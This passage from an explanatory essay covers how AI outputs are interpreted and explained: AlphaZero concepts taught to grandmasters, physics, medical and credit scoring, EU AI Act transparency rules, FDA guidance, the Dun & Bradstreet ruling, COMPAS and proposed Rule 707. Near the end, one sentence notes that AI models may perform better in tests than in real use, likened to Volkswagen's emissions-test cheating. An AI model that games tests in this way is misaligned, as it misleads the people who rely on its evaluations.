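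Weights found this way might represent something useless or something every good player knows, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if positions illustrating it helped another AI system that didn't yet know the concept play similar positions better. The concept also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. To choose where to look, the researchers had counted the independent patterns of activation that each set of games produced, and found more for AlphaZero's games in two late layers.

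The researchers turned the remaining concepts into puzzles. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook to continue an attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues find the concept hard to name without oversimplifying it, but they describe it roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

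Four top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried such puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried more. Afterwards they were better at finding AlphaZero's moves, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. This is encouraging, but the sample was very small, and no comparison group practised without seeing the solutions. Some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles, or from learning to expect surprising moves.

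The study needed expertise in both AI models and chess. Model specialists extracted the concepts but could not easily explain them. The grandmasters could see the point of a quiet queen move without knowing anything about activations, while a beginner shown the same solution would have learned little.

### Physics that physicists cannot follow

Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who studies AI in physics, expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions physicists can't understand. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. Independent confirmation of results, which Doboszewski and Elder argue is enough for scientists to trust an opaque method, would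 not satisfy him, because it can show that a result is reliable without explaining why it is true.

Krenn proposes building tools, perhaps using AI, that break such solutions into manageable pieces. This could work well for a solution with a regular structure. But physicists could understand every piece and still not see why the whole works, as students sometimes follow each line of a proof without grasping its idea. If an AI system divides up the solution, physicists would also have to check that the pieces accurately represent it. One test is to change a piece, predict the effect and run the solution again. For a solution stored in a neural network, the complexity proofs by Adolfi and colleagues mean that no known method can guarantee finding the best pieces quickly.

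Puzzles like the grandmasters' may not help scientists, because science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle. Newsroom America also reports that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with methods they could not fully explain to colleagues. A grandmaster who plays better without being able to say why has still gained what a player wants, but a physicist who makes better predictions without being able to explain them has a useful skill that does not meet Krenn's standard of understanding.

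### What each kind of training catches

Training in machine learning helps people avoid some technical mistakes. A model specialist can learn that a Shapley value of zero does not mean an input was irrelevant, that two columns with the same information can share the credit, and that stated probabilities need checking against outcomes. The experiments with data scientists suggest that people do not reliably use this knowledge when they can read an easy answer off a chart.

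Domain training helps people notice outputs that make no sense in their field. The engineers who worked with Rudin on New York's power grid spotted errors in the data that her team could correct. This knowledge helps most when the model is simple enough to read or the specialist can judge the case independently. It helps less in hard cases, where a doctor is unsure and has the most reason to consult the model.

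Knowledge of a field and knowledge of AI models concern different facts, so neither can replace the other. If a model flags a shadow on a lung scan as cancer, a radiologist may recognise the shadow as an old scar, but she cannot tell from one scan whether the model regularly mistakes scars for tumours. A model specialist can collect all the model's false alarms but may not see that the images all show scars. Together they could find the fault and work out when to distrust the model.

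A participant in the workshop held by Bhatt and colleagues said that doctors need to know how a diagnostic model works and when it fails before they feel comfortable overruling it. Doctors may have no time to learn this, and medical schools may have no room to teach it. The paper suggests that a new profession, trained in both medicine and machine learning, could emerge to explain models' behaviour to other clinicians.

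## What laws, courts and product documents say about the intended reader

Laws, judgments and product documents show which readers lawmakers and companies have in mind for an AI system's output, and what those readers are supposed to receive with it. Only experiments like those with patients and data scientists can show whether anyone understands the output.

### Professional users in the European Union

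The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current wording of the main transparency rule, which requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. For a credit score, the deployer is the lender, so the intended reader is a credit officer rather than the applicant.

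The developer must also supply instructions that deployers can understand, covering the system's purpose, how accurate it is, what could change its accuracy, the foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, and how staff should oversee it. The instructions must always state the accuracy, but they must include information for explaining or interpreting an output only "where applicable".

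Instructions for the lender's scorecard might explain what a score of 73% means and warn that scores are less reliable for self-employed people. A credit officer could use this information without knowing the weights. Article 13 does not mention weights or require that a person can follow the calculation, so a neural network could probably comply if its instructions were good enough. But the article doesn't define "interpret". If it means that a credit officer must be able to see why a particular applicant got 73%, many networks would have trouble complying.

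These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The amendment's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

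Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a private bank starts using a scoring model in November 2027 and the model's design stays the same, Article 13 may never apply to it.

The amendment also weakened a related duty. The original Act required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but they now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The Act still relies on staff who can interpret outputs.

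### Doctors who can check a recommendation

American law distinguishes between software that advises health professionals and software that advises patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a 2016 law excludes some software for professionals from that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

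- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms and individual test results.
- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so to rely mainly on their own judgement.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the software, which data they used and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also point out anything unusual about the patient's data, such as a missing test result. The FDA recommends this even when the software is complex or secret, and it advises putting the most useful information first to avoid overloading the reader.

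Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. A doctor might notice that the program did not have the patient's latest test result, or that its developers had tested it only on younger people. She could then reject the recommendation without following the calculation. The test of independent review is therefore much easier to pass than Lipton's test of simulatability, which requires that a person can work through every step.

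The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the test, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate a similar program that predicts them for the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

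Only software whose users are professionals can be excluded from the definition of a device, so software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device, however well it explains them. Such software is not banned, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding. It mostly concerns what developers intend and provide, although it mentions that some may need to test whether users can actually review a recommendation. Covington observes that the guidance does not address consumer tools, so it offers little help in deciding how the rules apply to a general chatbot that a patient asks about a headache.

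### A refused phone contract in Austria

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people have the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that means for a credit score.

A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment the phone company had used.

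An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A statistician could use all this to recalculate CK's score and see whether the agency had treated other people the same way, but most phone customers could not.

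The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not readily understand it. A company cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its calculations are too complex. The Court suggested that, for a credit score, it might be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result.

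The lender's scorecard shows how this differs from publishing the model. An applicant who receives the formula log-odds = −2 + 2*a* + *b* has the entire model but may not be able to use it. The lender could instead write, "Without the missed payment, your estimated risk would have been 27% instead of 73%, and we would have approved the loan." It could produce the same kind of statement for an opaque model, such as a neural network, by changing one input and running the model again. Whether an applicant can understand an explanation therefore doesn't depend only on whether the model is readable.

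Such a statement covers only the changes the lender chooses to test. The lender might truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she were ten years older, which she cannot act on, without mentioning that paying off a small debt would also have been enough. Testing one change is quick, but Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision can be very hard for a large network.

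A clear explanation can also be false. "Equal weight" is easy to understand, but CK could not tell whether it described the assessment the phone company had received. The Court ruled that if the two results differed, the agency would have to explain how it had reached the one actually used.

If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with this requirement. The customer gets an explanation she can understand, while a court or regulator, with an expert's help if necessary, can examine material she may never see. The Austrian court still had to decide CK's dispute (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

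### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right that can also apply when a loan officer considers a score and then decides. Under this right, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*).

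This mainly explains the decision rather than the model. A lender might tell an applicant that it rejects anyone with a risk score of 50% or more, that hers was 73%, and that a loan officer checked her income but found no reason to make an exception. She would then know how much the score mattered, but perhaps not why it was 73%.

The right covers only certain high-risk systems and decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right applies only where EU law does not already provide one like it. An AlgoSoc opinion article argues that these limits, and the overlap with the GDPR, may reduce the right's practical effect. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) stresses that consumers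 cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they do not know why the company made it.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The postponement does not cover the chapter that contains Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives that date as 2 August 2026. On this reading, the right already applies. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

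### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low or that the application did not meet the lender's internal standards. Notices generally list no more than four reasons, such as card balances that are too high relative to credit limits.

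Most applicants can understand a reason like this and spot an obvious mistake, such as a balance on a card they never owned. But the list may not show them what to change. Suppose an applicant has a missed payment and a new account, and the lender rejects everyone with a risk of 50% or more. Both facts raised the applicant's risk, so the notice may list both. If only the account becomes more than a year old, the risk falls from 73% to 50%, and the lender will still reject the application. If only the missed payment becomes more than a year old, the risk falls to 27%, and the lender will approve it. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested would include this information.

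A lender that uses a neural network first has to work out which inputs were the principal reasons for its decision. Attribution methods often give different answers, so two lenders with the same model could send the same applicant different reasons.

### Risk scores and judges

Judges also have to interpret outputs, usually without training in statistics or machine learning. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin defendant challenged the use of a COMPAS risk score in sentencing. Chesterman recounts in *AI’s “Black Box” Problem* that the trial judge had ruled out probation because the score indicated a high chance of reoffending. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 because other factors independently supported it and the score was "not determinative". It also required any future COMPAS score to come with a written warning to judges that the software is proprietary and its accuracy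 is limited.

The warning gives a judge reason to be cautious but no way to check the score. A judge could not learn from it that a clerk had mistyped the number of past arrests, or work out how much less weight to give the score. As in the experiments with data scientists, a reader may know that a tool has limits and still accept a plausible result. The secrecy was also avoidable in principle, since Rudin found that a published list of three rules predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

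### Machine-generated evidence without an expert

When an expert witness uses an AI tool, American courts can require the expert to show that the tool is reliable, and the other side can question the expert about it. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, sees a gap in the rules for witnesses who are not experts. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A jury could hear this conclusion without hearing from anyone who could explain how ChatGPT reached it or how often it is wrong.

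A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, was meant to fill this gap. Under the wording Law360 quotes, courts could admit machine-generated evidence without an expert only if it met Rule 702's standards for expert testimony. Those standards require sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The proposal exempted the output of "basic scientific instruments". Law360 says the rule would cover, for example, a computer analysis of whether two works are similar enough to raise a copyright problem.

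Under Rule 707, a judge would have decided whether the software's output was reliable enough for jurors to hear. The judge would have needed evidence of that reliability, which in practice might often have come from an expert. The rule would not have required jurors to understand the software.

The proposed rule has stalled. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended publishing it for comment. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Association for Justice objected that it was too broad, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal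 Rules*.

In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* recommended no action for the time being. The committee revised the draft and planned further study, including a small conference in the autumn. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's whole effort to write rules for AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Bellin's paper proposes a solution based on hearsay law, which restricts testimony about what someone said outside court.

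### Chatbots and their documentation

The largest group of readers is the general public. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, far more people than have any training in machine learning. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, answers in ordinary language, so OpenAI clearly intends lay readers to understand the text, but not necessarily to see how likely an answer is to be right or what led the model to it.

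Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, according to the European Commission. Developers must also add marks that software can detect to AI-generated content. According to FPF's timeline, systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply with this second requirement. These marks are an unusual kind of output because they are meant to be read first by another program, rather than by lay readers or specialists. Telling users that an answer comes from an AI system may make them more careful, but it does not show them which answers need the most care.

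ChatGPT's users have long seen a one-line notice that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The notice is easy to understand, but it is the same whether the model is guessing or answering a question it nearly always gets right. Companies publish much more detail in technical reports and in system cards, which are released with a model and describe tests of its abilities, risks and safeguards.

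Useful information about a model can end up only in a technical document. In 2023, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities were less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Readers had to know what calibration and reinforcement learning were to understand this. Lay readers would also have had to work out what it meant for their own conversations with the model, which did not show those probabilities.

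Some of this material would be easy to put in plain language. For example, Artificial Analysis's results imply that Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 17 in 100 factual test questions wrongly, a figure most adults could understand. Readers would also need a description of the questions, which may be much harder than the ones people usually ask. Article 13 will require developers of high-risk systems to give accuracy information to deployers, but it doesn't entitle somebody who uses an ordinary chatbot at home to that information.

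### Reasons or tested reliability

These rules reflect a disagreement about whether people need reasons for an output or only good evidence that the system works. The Court of Justice based its ruling on the need for reasons. It held that the GDPR right to contest an automated decision would not fully protect people who could not understand why the decision was made. Chesterman adds that some decisions are legitimate only if the process behind them is open, even when the result is correct.

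The opposing argument is that tested reliability matters more than an explanation, and medicine is its best example. Regulators approve drugs that do well in clinical trials even if nobody knows exactly how they work. By the same reasoning, patients should prefer an opaque model that saves more lives in a trial to a readable one that saves fewer. An explanation can even do harm if it is inaccurate or persuades people to accept a wrong answer. Chesterman accepts this reasoning for medicine but not for legal decisions, which are supposed to rest on an assessment of the individual rather than a forecast from other people's cases.

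Credit falls between the two, because a lender makes a forecast but the applicant may have a right to contest it. Suppose tests show that a model is right about 900 of every 1,000 applicants, and it rejects a woman because her record contains somebody else's missed payment. The model is working as it did in the tests, so its accuracy gives nobody a reason to review her case. If the lender tells her the missed payment was the main reason, she can point out the mistake at once.

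Reasons are much less useful for finding a fault that affects a whole group. If the model wrongly rejects twice as many applicants from one town as from another, each rejected applicant may receive a plausible reason without being able to see the pattern. Chesterman describes a system at Amazon that learned from ten years of data to mark down women's job applications. Programmers discovered the problem, and the company shut the system down. A rejected candidate who received a list of her own weaknesses would have had little chance of discovering the problem herself.

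Tests can mislead too. Chesterman recalls that Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests and made its cars seem cleaner than they were on the road. AI models may also do better in tests than in use, as the chatbots did better with full medical scenarios than in conversations with people. Evidence of reliability is therefore most convincing when independent testers collect it under the conditions in which people will use the system.

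Chesterman thinks courts can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure, and with ordinary technical complexity by calling experts. For models that even experts cannot explain, he sees three options: finding new kinds of explanation, accepting that some machine decisions have no explanation, or not letting machines make certain decisions. In the EU, the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling largely removes the second option for fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. A lender that cannot explain such a decision in terms the applicant understands would have to change the model or have a person decide.
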